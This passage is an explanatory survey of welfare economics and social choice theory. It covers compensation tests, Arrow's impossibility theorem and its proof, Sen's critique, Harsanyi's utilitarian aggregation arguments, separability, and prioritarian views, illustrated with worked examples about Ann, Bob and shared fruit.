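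Now suppose the reform has happened and someone proposes to undo it. Bob would gain and Ann would lose, but Bob could compensate her by dividing the old harvest as in the fourth row. He would then have 6 loaves instead of 5, and Ann would give up 11 loaves for 10 apples, each worth two loaves to her. The reversal therefore also passes the test, so anyone who follows the test should carry out the reform, repeal it and then carry it out again.

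Scitovsky proposed that a change should count as an improvement only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. This removes the contradiction, but whether a reform passes then depends on how people share the harvest. With the division in the second row, neither the reform nor its repeal counts as an improvement. With the division in the third row, the reform does, because no division of the old harvest could make both people as well off. If Ann had 6 of the 20 old apples, Bob would have 14 apples and 10 loaves, worth 17 loaves to him, while his share in the third row is worth 22.

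Paul Samuelson argued in 1950 that the new harvest is better than the old one only if, for every way of dividing the old one, some division of the new one would make everybody better off. Neither of our harvests meets this standard. A harvest with more of everything does, but few reforms are like that, so the standard leaves most policies unranked. Even a reform that meets it could leave someone worse off, because the better division may never happen.

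Adding up money gains does not avoid the problem. The economist Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the total can favour both a change and its reversal. Feldman explains that this contradiction does not arise if there is only one good, or if relative prices stay the same, as cost–benefit studies normally assume.

### Arrow's theorem

Compensation tests were one attempt to rank options without comparing people. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do it. The rule takes each person's ranking of the options and returns a social ranking. Arrow's conditions, in a now common form, are:

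- Unrestricted domain: the rule must work whatever rankings people have.
- A complete and transitive social ranking: the rule must be able to compare any two options, and its ranking must be transitive, so that it never goes round in a circle.
- The Pareto principle, in a weak form: if everybody prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
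- No dictator: there is nobody whose preference between any two options always becomes society's preference, whatever everyone else thinks.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions.

Majority voting can produce preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose the council could afford the pool after all. Ann ranks the garden first, then the pool, then the skate park. Bob ranks the pool first, then the skate park, then the garden. Their neighbour Dan ranks the skate park first, then the garden, then the pool. Ann and Dan prefer the garden to the pool, Ann and Bob prefer the pool to the skate park, and Bob and Dan prefer the skate park to the garden.

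We could instead give each option 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. This always gives a transitive ranking, but it violates independence. If only Ann and Bob vote, the garden gets 2 points and the skate park gets 1. Now suppose they learn that the pool will be unheated, and each moves it down one place. The garden still has 2 points, but the skate park now has 3, although neither Ann nor Bob has changed their mind about which of the two they prefer.

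Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend independence in *Welfarist Control Design*, a guide for engineers whose systems share out scarce resources automatically. They argue that without independence, someone could reverse the ranking of two options by changing how people evaluate a third.

### Why no rule meets the conditions

One standard proof uses the idea of a decisive group. A group is decisive if, for any two options, society prefers one to the other whenever every member of the group does, whatever everyone else thinks. By the Pareto principle, the group of all citizens is decisive. The proof shows that we can keep shrinking a decisive group, with each smaller group still decisive, until only one person is left.

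We first show that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose a group can get the garden ranked above the skate park even when everyone else disagrees. Suppose also that its members rank the garden first, the skate park second and the pool third, while everyone else ranks the skate park above the other two. Society ranks the garden above the skate park because the group gets its way, and the skate park above the pool because everyone does. By transitivity, society ranks the garden above the pool.

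We assumed nothing about how the people outside the group rank the garden against the pool. By independence, the collective ranking of these two options depends only on how each person ranks them against each other, so the group gets the garden ranked above the pool whatever the others think. A similar argument shows that the group can get the pool ranked above the skate park. Repeating these steps extends its power to every pair of options, so the group is decisive.

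Now take any decisive group with at least two members, divide it into two parts and suppose people have these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A of the group | Garden | Skate park | Pool |
| Part B of the group | Skate park | Pool | Garden |
| Everyone else | Pool | Garden | Skate park |

The whole group prefers the skate park to the pool, so society does too. If society ranks the garden above the pool, Part A has got its way against everyone else, and by the argument above Part A is decisive. Otherwise, society ranks the pool at least as high as the garden, and since it ranks the skate park above the pool, it must also rank the skate park above the garden. Only Part B prefers the skate park to the garden, so in this case Part B is decisive.

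Either way, a smaller group is decisive. We can divide that group again and continue until one person remains, who is a dictator. (If nobody is outside the group, the last row of the table is empty and the argument still works.)

### What Arrow's rule never learns

The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* that Arrow's framework excludes comparisons between people from the start. The rule uses only each person's ranking of the options. If Ann prefers the garden and Bob the skate park, it must rank the two options the same way whether the skate park would mildly annoy Ann or ruin her life. Sen took the theorem to show how little we can do without information about who is worse off or who gains more.

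Sen proved that replacing each person's ranking with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities does not solve the problem if we may still multiply each person's numbers separately. These utilities show how strongly a person prefers one thing to another relative to a third. Suppose Bob's utility is 0 for the garden and 0.6 for the skate park. By changing his unit, we can turn these into 0 and 1,000, or 0 and 0.001. Under independence we may look only at his utilities for those two options, and the only information that stays the same whatever unit we choose is that he prefers the skate park, which we already knew from his ranking.

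Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, blame independence instead. They split it into two requirements. The first is that society's choice from a menu of available options must not depend on people's preferences about anything off the menu. The second, which Arrow assumed without stating, is that the ranking of two options must not change when other options join or leave the menu. They argue that both requirements discard relevant information.

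They illustrate the first with an example from David Pearce about five children in a kindergarten. Four prefer *x*, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to *y*, which gives them 1,000 each. The fifth has a fatal illness that only *y* would cure. If we know only who prefers what, *x* has four supporters and *y* has one. But suppose we also ask the children about possibilities in which one of the first four dies instead. One toy hardly matters to them compared with their own lives. If we rescale each child's utilities to run from 0 for dying to 1 for the best outcome, *x* scores 4 and *y* scores almost 5.

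For the second requirement, they borrow an example from Sen. A dinner guest may take an apple from a bowl that holds two, but leave it if it is the last one. Both cases include the choice between taking that apple and taking nothing, but the guest can reasonably choose differently depending on what else is in the bowl.

Peitler and Schlag weaken the requirements by letting an extra option affect the ranking only if somebody finds it better than all the other options or worse than all of them. Weakening either requirement and keeping the other leaves exactly one rule that treats people alike, respects the Pareto principle and ranks risky options consistently. It is a form of relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them.

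The kindergarten example is a strong argument for looking beyond the menu. Treating the children's scales as equal is easy there because each scale has the child's own death at the bottom. But if Ann's worst option is a noisy skate park and Bob's is losing his home, the same rescaling counts these two losses as equally bad. Peitler and Schlag's rule therefore compares Ann with Bob, although they never ask anyone to make that comparison.

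### From comparable units to the sum

Sen keeps independence and gives the rule the comparisons it lacks. The rule now receives everyone's utilities for each option, and independence means that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. If we can compare units of utility but not levels, we may choose each person's zero separately, so adding a constant to all of Ann's numbers must not change the social ranking. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that if we also require anonymity and the Pareto principle, the only rule left is to add up the utilities.

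To derive this for two people, we compare the outcome (*a*, *b*), which gives Ann *a* units and Bob *b*, with (*a* + *d*, *b* − *d*), which gives Ann *d* more and Bob *d* fewer.

1. Subtract *a* from all of Ann's numbers and *b* − *d* from all of Bob's. This only moves their zeros, so it does not change the ranking. The first outcome becomes (0, *d*) and the second becomes (*d*, 0).
2. These outcomes differ only in who has which number. By anonymity they are equally good, so the original outcomes are equally good too. Moving units from one person to the other therefore never matters.
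3. Now take any two outcomes. Move units between Ann and Bob in one of them until Ann has the same amount in both. If the totals are equal, Bob also has the same amount in both, and the outcomes are equally good. If not, Bob has more in the outcome with the larger total, and by the Pareto principle that outcome is better.

The Pareto principle and anonymity could not rank (10, 1) against (6, 4) on their own, but now we can rank them. Moving 4 units from Bob to Ann turns (6, 4) into (10, 0), which is just as good. Since (10, 1) gives Bob more than (10, 0) does and Ann the same, it is better than (10, 0), and so better than (6, 4). With more than two people, we make the same kind of move between one pair at a time.

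We compare units only in the second step. One unit on Ann's scale must be the same size as one unit on Bob's, or swapping (0, *d*) for (*d*, 0) would not be an exchange of equal amounts. If Bob's units were three times as large as Ann's, anonymity would give us no reason to treat the two outcomes as equally good. Without anonymity, we get a weighted sum, in which Ann's utility might count for more than Bob's. D'Aspremont and Mongin show this under slightly different conditions in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. They also show that instead of assuming that only units are comparable, we can require the social ranking to meet the conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern place on a person's preferences under risk, which is how John Harsanyi argued for the sum.

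Critics of utilitarianism are most likely to object to shifting each person's zero separately. Suppose Bob is in agony at −50, Ann is comfortable at 50, and we can give 4 units to either of them. Once we shift their zeros, the choice is between (0, 4) and (4, 0), and the numbers no longer show that Bob is in agony. If we can tell that he is worse off than Ann, we have no reason to insist on a ranking that ignores it. So the theorem supports utilitarianism if we can compare only units, but it is no argument against someone who thinks that we can also compare levels and that levels matter.

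The theorem also assumes that people's units of utility are comparable. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, note that Arrow argued explicitly against such comparisons, and that economists have often criticised the later results for not explaining when the comparisons are justified. Caradonna and Raines try to fill this gap by looking for a common unit in people's preferences. Robbins could accept the derivation and still say that setting the exchange rate between Ann's unit and Bob's is a value judgement.

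If we can compare levels of utility but not units, we cannot add utilities across people, but we can still tell who is worst off. Hall and colleagues set out the rules that remain, each of which ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person, the best-off person or someone in between. Applying the same increasing function to everyone's numbers keeps people in the same order, so it cannot affect these rules. Singling out the worst-off rule requires the further condition that moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, never makes things worse.

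Hall and colleagues apply the classification to households with solar panels. When the grid cannot take all their electricity, the operator must turn some of it away. If it knows how much utility each household loses per unit turned away, on a common scale, it can minimise the total loss. If it knows only who suffers most, it can make the largest loss as small as possible. If it cannot compare households at all, it can choose the option with the largest product of the households' gains, measuring each gain from a benchmark in which the grid takes no solar power. This works without comparisons because tripling one household's scale triples every product and leaves their order unchanged. But the rule violates independence, because the benchmark affects how the operator ranks other options.

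The table shows which rules remain if we keep independence, allow any utilities as input, and require that tiny changes in utility never cause sudden jumps in the ranking. The last two rows also assume anonymity.

| What we can compare | What we may do to the numbers without changing the ranking | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Multiply each person's numbers by a different positive number and add a different constant | Dictatorship only |
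| Levels only | Apply the same increasing function to everyone's numbers | Rank by one position, such as the worst-off person |
| Units only | Multiply everyone's numbers by the same positive number and add a different constant for each person | The sum |

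## Harsanyi's view: the sum follows from rational choice under risk

D'Aspremont and Gevers derived the sum by assuming that Ann's units of utility are the same size as Bob's. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a sum without assuming anything about units. He asked what a social ranking of uncertain prospects must look like if it is rational and respects what is good for each person. He proved that it must follow the sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, with each person's utility multiplied by some weight.

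Few economists were working on this question. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* that Arrow's framework assumed people know exactly what each option will bring. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think Harsanyi's work may be the most important in ethical theory in the past hundred years. His theorem is probably the best modern argument for summing utility across people.

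### Three premises

In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, the theorem assumes that:

- Each person's ranking of prospects meets the conditions of expected utility theory, so each person has a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale.
- The social ranking of prospects meets the same conditions.
- The ex ante Pareto principle holds. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

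In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi describes the social ranking as belonging to any one person who is trying to judge impartially, so it doesn't require a group mind. He thought each of us has two sets of preferences. Our personal preferences guide everyday choices and favour ourselves, our families and our friends. Our moral preferences are those we have in the possibly rare moments when we give everybody's interests the same weight. A rich woman might prefer low taxes and still judge that higher taxes would be better overall.

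Harsanyi required the social ranking to meet the conditions of expected utility theory because he thought we should be at least as rational in looking after everybody's interests as in looking after our own. Suppose the town council judges the garden better than the skate park, then learns that, whichever it picks, there is a one in ten chance that the builder will go bankrupt and the lot will stay empty. It would be odd for the council to change its mind, since the risk is the same either way. The independence condition rules out such reversals.

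The ex ante Pareto principle goes further than the ordinary Pareto principle, which compares only known outcomes, because we can apply it before we know who will win and who will lose. Suppose a new bus timetable gives every commuter a slightly better chance of catching the train. On any given morning, somebody may miss a train that the old timetable would have let them catch, so the ordinary principle can't rank the two timetables' outcomes that morning. But the new timetable is a better prospect for every commuter, so it is better by the ex ante principle. Harsanyi saw this as a form of individualism, in which what is good overall depends only on what is good for individuals, and the state has no interests of its own.

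Harsanyi counted the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, and he excluded sadism, envy and malice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow the philosopher John Broome in considering what is good for each person instead of what each person prefers, which leaves the proof unchanged.

### Apples and strawberries

Suppose we are handing out fruit to Ann and Bob. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0. An apple has utility 0.6 for Ann, meaning it is as good for her as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. A strawberry has utility 0.5 for Bob. How good is it overall if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry?

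We also need a scale for the social ranking. Let the outcome where both get bananas have the value 1 and the outcome where both get coconuts have the value 0. By the Pareto principle, every other way of handing out these fruits lies between the two. Let *x* be the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. This outcome is then as good as a gamble that gives both of them bananas with probability *x* and both of them coconuts otherwise.

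Now compare two coin flips:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| They win together | Ann gets an apple, Bob gets a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Exactly one wins | Ann gets an apple, Bob gets a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob gets a strawberry |

1. In both flips, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and a 50% chance of a coconut. Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry and a 50% chance of a coconut. The two flips are therefore equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob, so by the ex ante Pareto principle they are equally good overall.
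2. Consider the outcome in which Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. For Ann, the apple is as good as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. Bob gets a coconut whatever happens. So this outcome is as good overall as a 60% chance that Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and a 40% chance that both get coconuts.
3. The outcome in which Ann gets a banana and Bob gets a coconut must have some value on the social scale. Suppose it is 0.7. Then an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob has the value 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.
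4. Suppose that a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann has the value 0.3. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann has the value 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.
5. The flip in which exactly one wins has an even chance of 0.42 or 0.15, so its value is 0.285. The flip in which they win together has an even chance of *x* or 0, so its value is half of *x*. The two flips are equally good, so *x* is 0.57.

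This is a weighted sum of the two people's utilities, 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5. The same steps work with other numbers. If the apple has utility *a* for Ann, the strawberry has utility *s* for Bob, and the two outcomes in steps 3 and 4 have the values *w* and *v*, then *x* = *wa* + *vs*. The weights on these scales have to add up to 1, because the formula gives *w* + *v* when both people get bananas, and we have already given that outcome the value 1.

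The addition comes from expected utility, which is a probability-weighted sum. The swap in step 1 lets us replace a question about two people both gaining with a question about one or the other gaining by chance, and we already know how to add in that case.

The premises rule out multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them. If we multiplied, the outcome with the apple and the strawberry would have the value 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the flip in which Ann and Bob win together would have the value 0.15. The flip in which exactly one wins would have the value 0, because somebody always gets a coconut. We would then prefer the first flip, although neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to. Ranking outcomes by the worst-off person's utility has the same effect, since the first flip scores 0.25 and the second scores 0. Anyone who thinks it matters overall whether people win together, even when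 it doesn't matter to any of them, has to reject one of the premises, as some critics do.

The argument also works for larger groups. With ten people, we compare a one in ten chance that everybody gets their favourite fruit with a draw in which one person, chosen at random, gets theirs. Each person has a one in ten chance either way, so the two options are equally good, and the weighted sum follows as before. If people have different best and worst outcomes, we can extend their scales beyond 0 and 1.

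The proof assumes that we can combine any outcome for Ann with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi relied on this without stating it, as the philosopher Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the assumption is harmless, because an ethical theory can consider cases that are merely possible. The theorem also holds without it, but the proof is harder and more than one set of weights may fit. For example, if Ann and Bob always had the same outcomes and cared about them equally, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give the same ranking as weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

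### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem requires a weighted sum but does not determine the weights. The numbers 0.7 and 0.3 came from the social ranking we started with. If we had judged it better to give the only banana to Bob, his weight would have been larger than Ann's, and the ranking would still have satisfied all three premises.

The signs of the weights depend on which Pareto principle we use, as Pivato sets out in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. Harsanyi's first version required only that two prospects equally good for everyone be equally good overall. Someone who hated Bob could accept this and give him a negative weight, so that a strawberry for Bob made things worse. If we require that a prospect at least as good for everyone be at least as good overall, nobody's weight can be negative, but Bob's could still be zero. Only the full principle,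 which also counts a gain to one person as an improvement if nobody loses, makes every weight positive, and it still allows Ann's to be a million times as large as Bob's.

A weight also means little until we know the size of the unit it applies to. If we doubled all of Bob's numbers, so that a banana scored 2 for him and a strawberry scored 1, we could halve his weight to 0.15 and the total would stay the same. We could even build the weights into the scales, running Ann's from 0 to 0.7 and Bob's from 0 to 0.3, and then add 0.42 and 0.15 directly. So we can always write Harsanyi's weighted sum as an unweighted one, but this does not show that we are counting Ann and Bob equally.

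Under the theorem, the council may choose any positive exchange rate between Ann's unit and Bob's, but it must then use the same rate in every decision. If it counts Bob's unit double when it chooses the skate park, it can't count their units equally when it decides whether to build a road past his bedroom. Harsanyi compared this to probability. Rational people must act as if they gave every hypothesis a probability, even when they have too little evidence to do so objectively. He thought that rational and impartial people must likewise act as if they compared utilities between people.

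Harsanyi's theorem takes people's preferences as given. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, considers Sen's complaint that the weights may therefore depend on those preferences. Suppose Bob comes to like strawberries more, and their utility for him rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The council could then lower his weight from 0.3 to 0.1 without violating any of Harsanyi's premises. Mongin proved a version of the theorem that prevents this. It concerns a rule that must produce a social ranking from any set of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, much as Arrow's rule must produce one from any set of rankings. If the rule meets the independence of irrelevant alternatives, respects unanimous indifference and always returns a ranking that obeys expected utility theory, it must be a weighted sum with the same weights every time. Such a rule depends on the numbers themselves, so tripling all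 of Bob's can change the social ranking, as it did with the skate park. Making the weights equal requires a further condition that treats people alike.

### Treating people alike

Anonymity supplies that condition, if we can compare people's levels of well-being. Suppose there are two levels, "comfortable" and "thriving", and we have built the weights into Ann's and Bob's scales. Being comfortable has utility 0 for Ann and 0.1 for Bob, and thriving has utility 0.4 for Ann. By anonymity, it is just as good for Ann to be comfortable and Bob to thrive as it is for Ann to thrive and Bob to be comfortable. The second outcome has total utility 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The first must have the same total, so thriving has utility 0.5 for Bob.

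The step from comfortable to thriving is therefore worth 0.4 on both scales. The same reasoning works for any other pair of levels, so Bob's number is always Ann's plus 0.1. Since this difference is the same in every outcome, we can ignore it when we compare outcomes and use a single scale for everybody.

Suppose Ann and Bob are equally well off if both have bananas, and also if both have coconuts. By anonymity, it then can't matter which of them gets the only banana, so their weights must be equal. The apple and the strawberry together are then worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. If we want weights of 0.7 and 0.3, we have to say that having a banana instead of a coconut makes a bigger difference to Ann's life than to Bob's. To get equal weights, we only had to know when Ann and Bob are equally well off, not who gains more. In the last section, anonymity and comparisons of levels were not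 enough for a sum. They are enough here because the social ranking of prospects also has to obey expected utility theory and the ex ante Pareto principle.

Once people share a utility scale, the argument for the sum is short. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a nontechnical introduction to the theorem, compares two outcomes for a pair of people. In one, each has utility 1. In the other, one person has 2 and the other has 0. If a coin flip decides who gets the 2, each person's expected utility is 1, so the flip is as good for each of them as having 1 for certain, and therefore as good overall. By anonymity, it doesn't matter who gets the 2, so the flip is also as good as giving it to one of them outright. The two outcomes are therefore equally good.

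*Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, an essay for people who want to do as much good as possible, makes a similar argument for large numbers of people. It concludes that giving a benefit to a million people is exactly a million times as good as giving it to one of them, if that one is representative of the rest. For example, a 1% chance that a hundred people all get a mosquito net is as good as a random draw that gives a net to exactly one of them, because each person has a 1% chance of a net either way. If it doesn't matter which of them gets the single net, then 1% of the value of a hundred nets is the value of one net, so a hundred nets are a hundred times as good as one. Accepting all the premises means giving up the feeling, which many of us have, that the hundredth net adds less than the first.

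Harsanyi's argument concerns the sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so he needed a reason to think these numbers are worth adding. He gave the example of a man who pays $5 for a one in a thousand chance of winning $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the price, so the man must care about winning roughly a thousand times as much as he minds losing the $5. Perhaps he needs a deposit for a car and can easily do without the $5. Harsanyi concluded that people's gambles show how much they want the prize, not just whether they enjoy gambling. If someone has risked their life to escape a government that barred them from university, we have good evidence that education matters a great deal to them, and he thought society should therefore give it more weight. Critics reply that such numbers may not measure how much better off a person would be.

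### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had published another argument for the sum two years earlier, in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). Suppose somebody prefers capitalism to socialism because they are a millionaire under capitalism and would be a badly paid official under socialism. Nobody would call this a moral judgement. But if they had to choose between the two systems knowing only that they had an equal chance of ending up in each social position, they could not favour themselves, and Harsanyi held that their preference would then be a moral judgement.

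If there are *n* people in society, this impartial observer has a 1/*n* chance of being each of them. A rational observer maximises expected utility, which here is (*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ)/*n*, the average utility in society. As long as the number of people stays the same, ranking options by average utility gives the same order as ranking them by total utility.

The observer has to imagine taking on each person's tastes and character as well as their circumstances. An observer who hates seafood, for example, must not judge a fish lover's dinner by their own disgust. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state this as the principle that one prospect is at least as good for Ann as another exactly when the observer would find it at least as preferable if they had to take Ann's place. This principle has the same role in the argument as the ex ante Pareto principle had in the proof with the coin flips.

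In the fruit example, the observer needs one scale that covers both being Ann and being Bob. Suppose that on this scale, being Ann with a coconut has utility 0.2 and being Ann with a banana has 0.9. For Ann, an apple is 60% of the way from a coconut to a banana. The same must hold for the observer in her place, so being Ann with an apple has utility 0.62. Suppose also that being Bob with a coconut has utility 0.5 and being Bob with a banana has 0.8. For Bob, a strawberry is halfway between the two, so being Bob with a strawberry has utility 0.65.

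| | Coconut | Apple (Ann) or strawberry (Bob) | Banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Ann | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Being Bob | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Equal chance of being either | 0.35 | 0.635 | 0.85 |

In the last row, the middle outcome is 57% of the way from the worst to the best, since 0.285 is 57% of 0.5. This matches the 0.57 in the earlier proof because the gaps between a coconut and a banana are 0.7 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob, the same as their weights in that proof. The observer thinks a banana makes more difference to someone in Ann's place than to someone in Bob's.

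So the observer argument explains where the weights come from, which the aggregation theorem does not. But the observer can fill in the table only by comparing life as Ann with life as Bob, and Robbins would ask what evidence supports that comparison. Harsanyi thought that we make such comparisons by imagining ourselves in another person's place, and that we can't avoid making them. For example, someone with one nut left at the end of a trip has to decide who in the family needs it most, despite any philosophical doubts about comparing their needs.

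Harsanyi thought the observer argument gave more insight into the nature of morality, while the aggregation theorem had the advantage of much weaker assumptions. The economist William Vickrey had suggested an idea similar to the observer argument in 1945, though Harsanyi arrived at his independently. John Rawls later used a similar choice behind a "veil of ignorance" to argue against utilitarianism.

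### Separability

In his 1955 paper, Harsanyi also endorsed an argument, published by the economist Marcus Fleming in 1952, that does not use probability. Its main premise, separability, is that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, which outcome is better does not depend on how anyone else is doing. Fleming's reason was that we know nothing about most of the people who might exist. If a choice affects only Ann and Bob, we shouldn't need to find out about Martians or people in the far future before we make it.

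Many rules violate separability. Suppose we rank outcomes by total utility minus the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person. We can give Ann and Bob 4 each, or give Ann 7 and Bob 3. Neither option affects a third person, Cat. If Cat has 4, the even split scores 12 − 0 = 12 and the uneven one scores 14 − 4 = 10. If Cat has 20, the even split scores 28 − 16 = 12 and the uneven one scores 30 − 17 = 13. So which option ranks higher depends on how well off Cat is. Some people who care about equality will not mind this.

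To derive the sum, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suppose that Ann likes only apples, Bob only bananas and Cat only coconuts, and that more is always better for each of them. They use a small slice of apple for Ann as their unit of measurement. Bob's first portion is the amount of banana that, if he had nothing, would be as good overall to give to him as the slice would be to give to Ann. His next portion is the amount that would be just as good to add to the first, and so on until they have divided up all his bananas. They divide Cat's coconuts the same way, then use Bob's first portion to measure out the rest of Ann's apples. Later portions will probably be bigger than earlier ones, since fruit tends to matter less to people who already have plenty.

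Now suppose we move a portion from Bob to Cat in two steps. First, Bob loses a portion and Ann gains her slice, which leaves things exactly as good as before, however much Cat has. Then Ann loses the slice and Cat gains a portion, which again leaves things equally good, however much Bob has. So we can always move a portion from Bob to Cat without making things better or worse. We can do the same from Cat to Ann, with Bob as the go-between.

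This lets us turn any outcome into an equally good one in which Ann has everything. If Ann has 2 portions, Bob 3 and Cat 1, this is as good as Ann having 6. If Ann has 4, Bob none and Cat 1, it is as good as Ann having 5. More is better for Ann, so the first outcome is better. We have ranked the two outcomes by adding up the portions. The argument requires at least three people, because with only two there is nobody unaffected and separability rules nothing out. It also requires that the social ranking be complete, transitive and free of sudden jumps.

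Harsanyi insisted that his case for utilitarianism would fail only if all three arguments failed. This defence would be stronger if they all supported the same ranking. *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark, 1980) shows that with complete information about people's welfare, the three arguments produce three different rankings, none of which is classical utilitarianism. This is less surprising given that the arguments add up different things. The portions of fruit are equal because we judged them equally good to hand out, while the utilities in the aggregation theorem come from how good various risks are for each person.

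### People who cannot decide

Harsanyi assumed that everyone can compare any two prospects, but often we can't. Ann may be able to say only that the utility of apples for her is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. She then has a set of utility scales instead of one, and she ranks one prospect at least as high as another only if it does at least as well on every scale in the set. If neither prospect does, she reserves judgement.

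Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extended the theorem to people like this. The social ranking may also have a set of scales, and the Pareto principle requires each of them to be a weighted sum of one scale from each person's set. But society doesn't have to use every combination, so it could ignore Ann's doubts and treat the apple as if its utility were certainly 0.6.

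Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, argue that society would then overlook a kind of agreement. Suppose we can either give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, or hold a lottery with a 51% chance that both get bananas and a 49% chance that both get coconuts. Bob prefers the lottery, since a strawberry has utility 0.5 for him. Ann can't decide which is better. So nobody thinks the apple and the strawberry are at least as good as the lottery. But if society keeps the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and uses only the highest of Ann's scales, it gives the apple and the strawberry a value of 0.57 and ranks them above the lottery. The ordinary Pareto principle does not prevent this, because Ann has not ranked the two options.

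Kurata and Nakamura therefore add a second principle, that if nobody thinks one prospect is at least as good as another, society must not think so either. They prove that society must then take every combination of people's scales into account, and must have a social scale for each combination that is a weighted sum of the scales in it. They assume that everybody ranks at least one pair of outcomes the same way on all their scales, such as two bananas and two coconuts. In our example, with the same weights throughout, the apple and the strawberry now have a value anywhere from 0.43 to 0.57, and society reserves judgement between them and the lottery. If everybody has the same set of scales, the two principles together require society to have that set too.

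So we can still add up people's utilities when they are unsure what is good for them, but the sum ranks fewer options. Society can call one prospect at least as good as another only if its sum is at least as high on every combination of people's scales, and each additional person with doubts multiplies the number of combinations.

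## Views that weight the sum towards the worse off

In Harsanyi's sum, Ann's weight stays the same however well or badly her life is going. An extra unit of well-being for her adds as much to the total when she is thriving as when she is in agony. Many philosophers and economists accept that we can compare Ann's gains with Bob's, and that a gain to one can outweigh a loss to the other, but still reject the plain sum because it ignores who gets what. They think gains to the worse off should count for more. (The economist Peter Diamond complained that the sum also ignores whether people had a fair chance, but that is a question about risk.)

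### The utility monster

The best-known example of this complaint is Robert Nozick's utility monster, which gains far more from our sacrifices than we lose. Nozick says in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that utilitarianism seems to require us all to end up "in the monster's maw" (passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Robert Nozick Utility Monsters and Experience Machines*, 2019).

Suppose ten people have 25 units of well-being each and the monster has 100. If we let the monster take everything, the ten will have 0 each. They lose 250 units between them, so a utilitarian should agree if the monster gains more than 250, even though it was already four times as well off as anyone else.

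A utilitarian can reply that no such creature exists. To outweigh everyone on Earth, the monster would have to be millions of times happier than any human, and we can't trust our reactions to a life we can't imagine. This is a reasonable reply about the monster, but the complaint also applies to ordinary cases. Suppose we can choose between (16, 1), which gives Ann 16 and Bob 1, and (7, 7). The plain sum ranks (16, 1) higher, by 17 to 14, and neither life is hard to imagine.

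### Giving priority to the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off the recipient is. It applies an increasing, strictly concave function, meaning one that rises more and more slowly, to each person's well-being and then adds the results. If the function is the square root, raising one person's well-being from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the total, and so does raising another's from 9 to 16. A gain of 3 units for the first person therefore counts as much as a gain of 7 for the second.

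Adding square roots gives (16, 1) a score of 4 + 1 = 5 and (7, 7) a score of about 5.3, so the even split is better. But a prioritarian does not always prefer the even split. (16, 4) scores 6 and (5, 5) scores about 4.5, because Ann's 11 extra units outweigh the 1 unit that Bob loses.

The monster must also gain more for the meal to be justified. Before the meal, the ten people contribute 5 each and the monster contributes 10, for a total of 60. To reach 60 on its own, the monster needs 3,600 units, so it must gain 3,500, compared with 250 under an unweighted sum. If it gains more than that, a prioritarian who uses square roots should still feed it.

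*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) discusses a case in which Thomas Nagel imagined having one healthy child and one with a painful disability. If the family moves to a suburb, the healthy child will flourish. If it moves to a city, the disabled child will get special treatment, but will gain less from it than the healthy child would from the suburb. Parfit gives the healthy child 25 and the disabled child 9 in the suburb, and 20 and 10 in the city. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, although other considerations might outweigh this.

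Adding square roots gives a different answer from Nagel's, since the suburb scores 8 and the city about 7.6. If we replace √*w* with −1/*w*, which flattens out faster, the city scores slightly higher, at −0.150 against −0.151. So prioritarianism is a family of rules that differ in how much priority they give to the worse off. Parfit says that the view does not tell us how much to give, and that we have to use our judgement.

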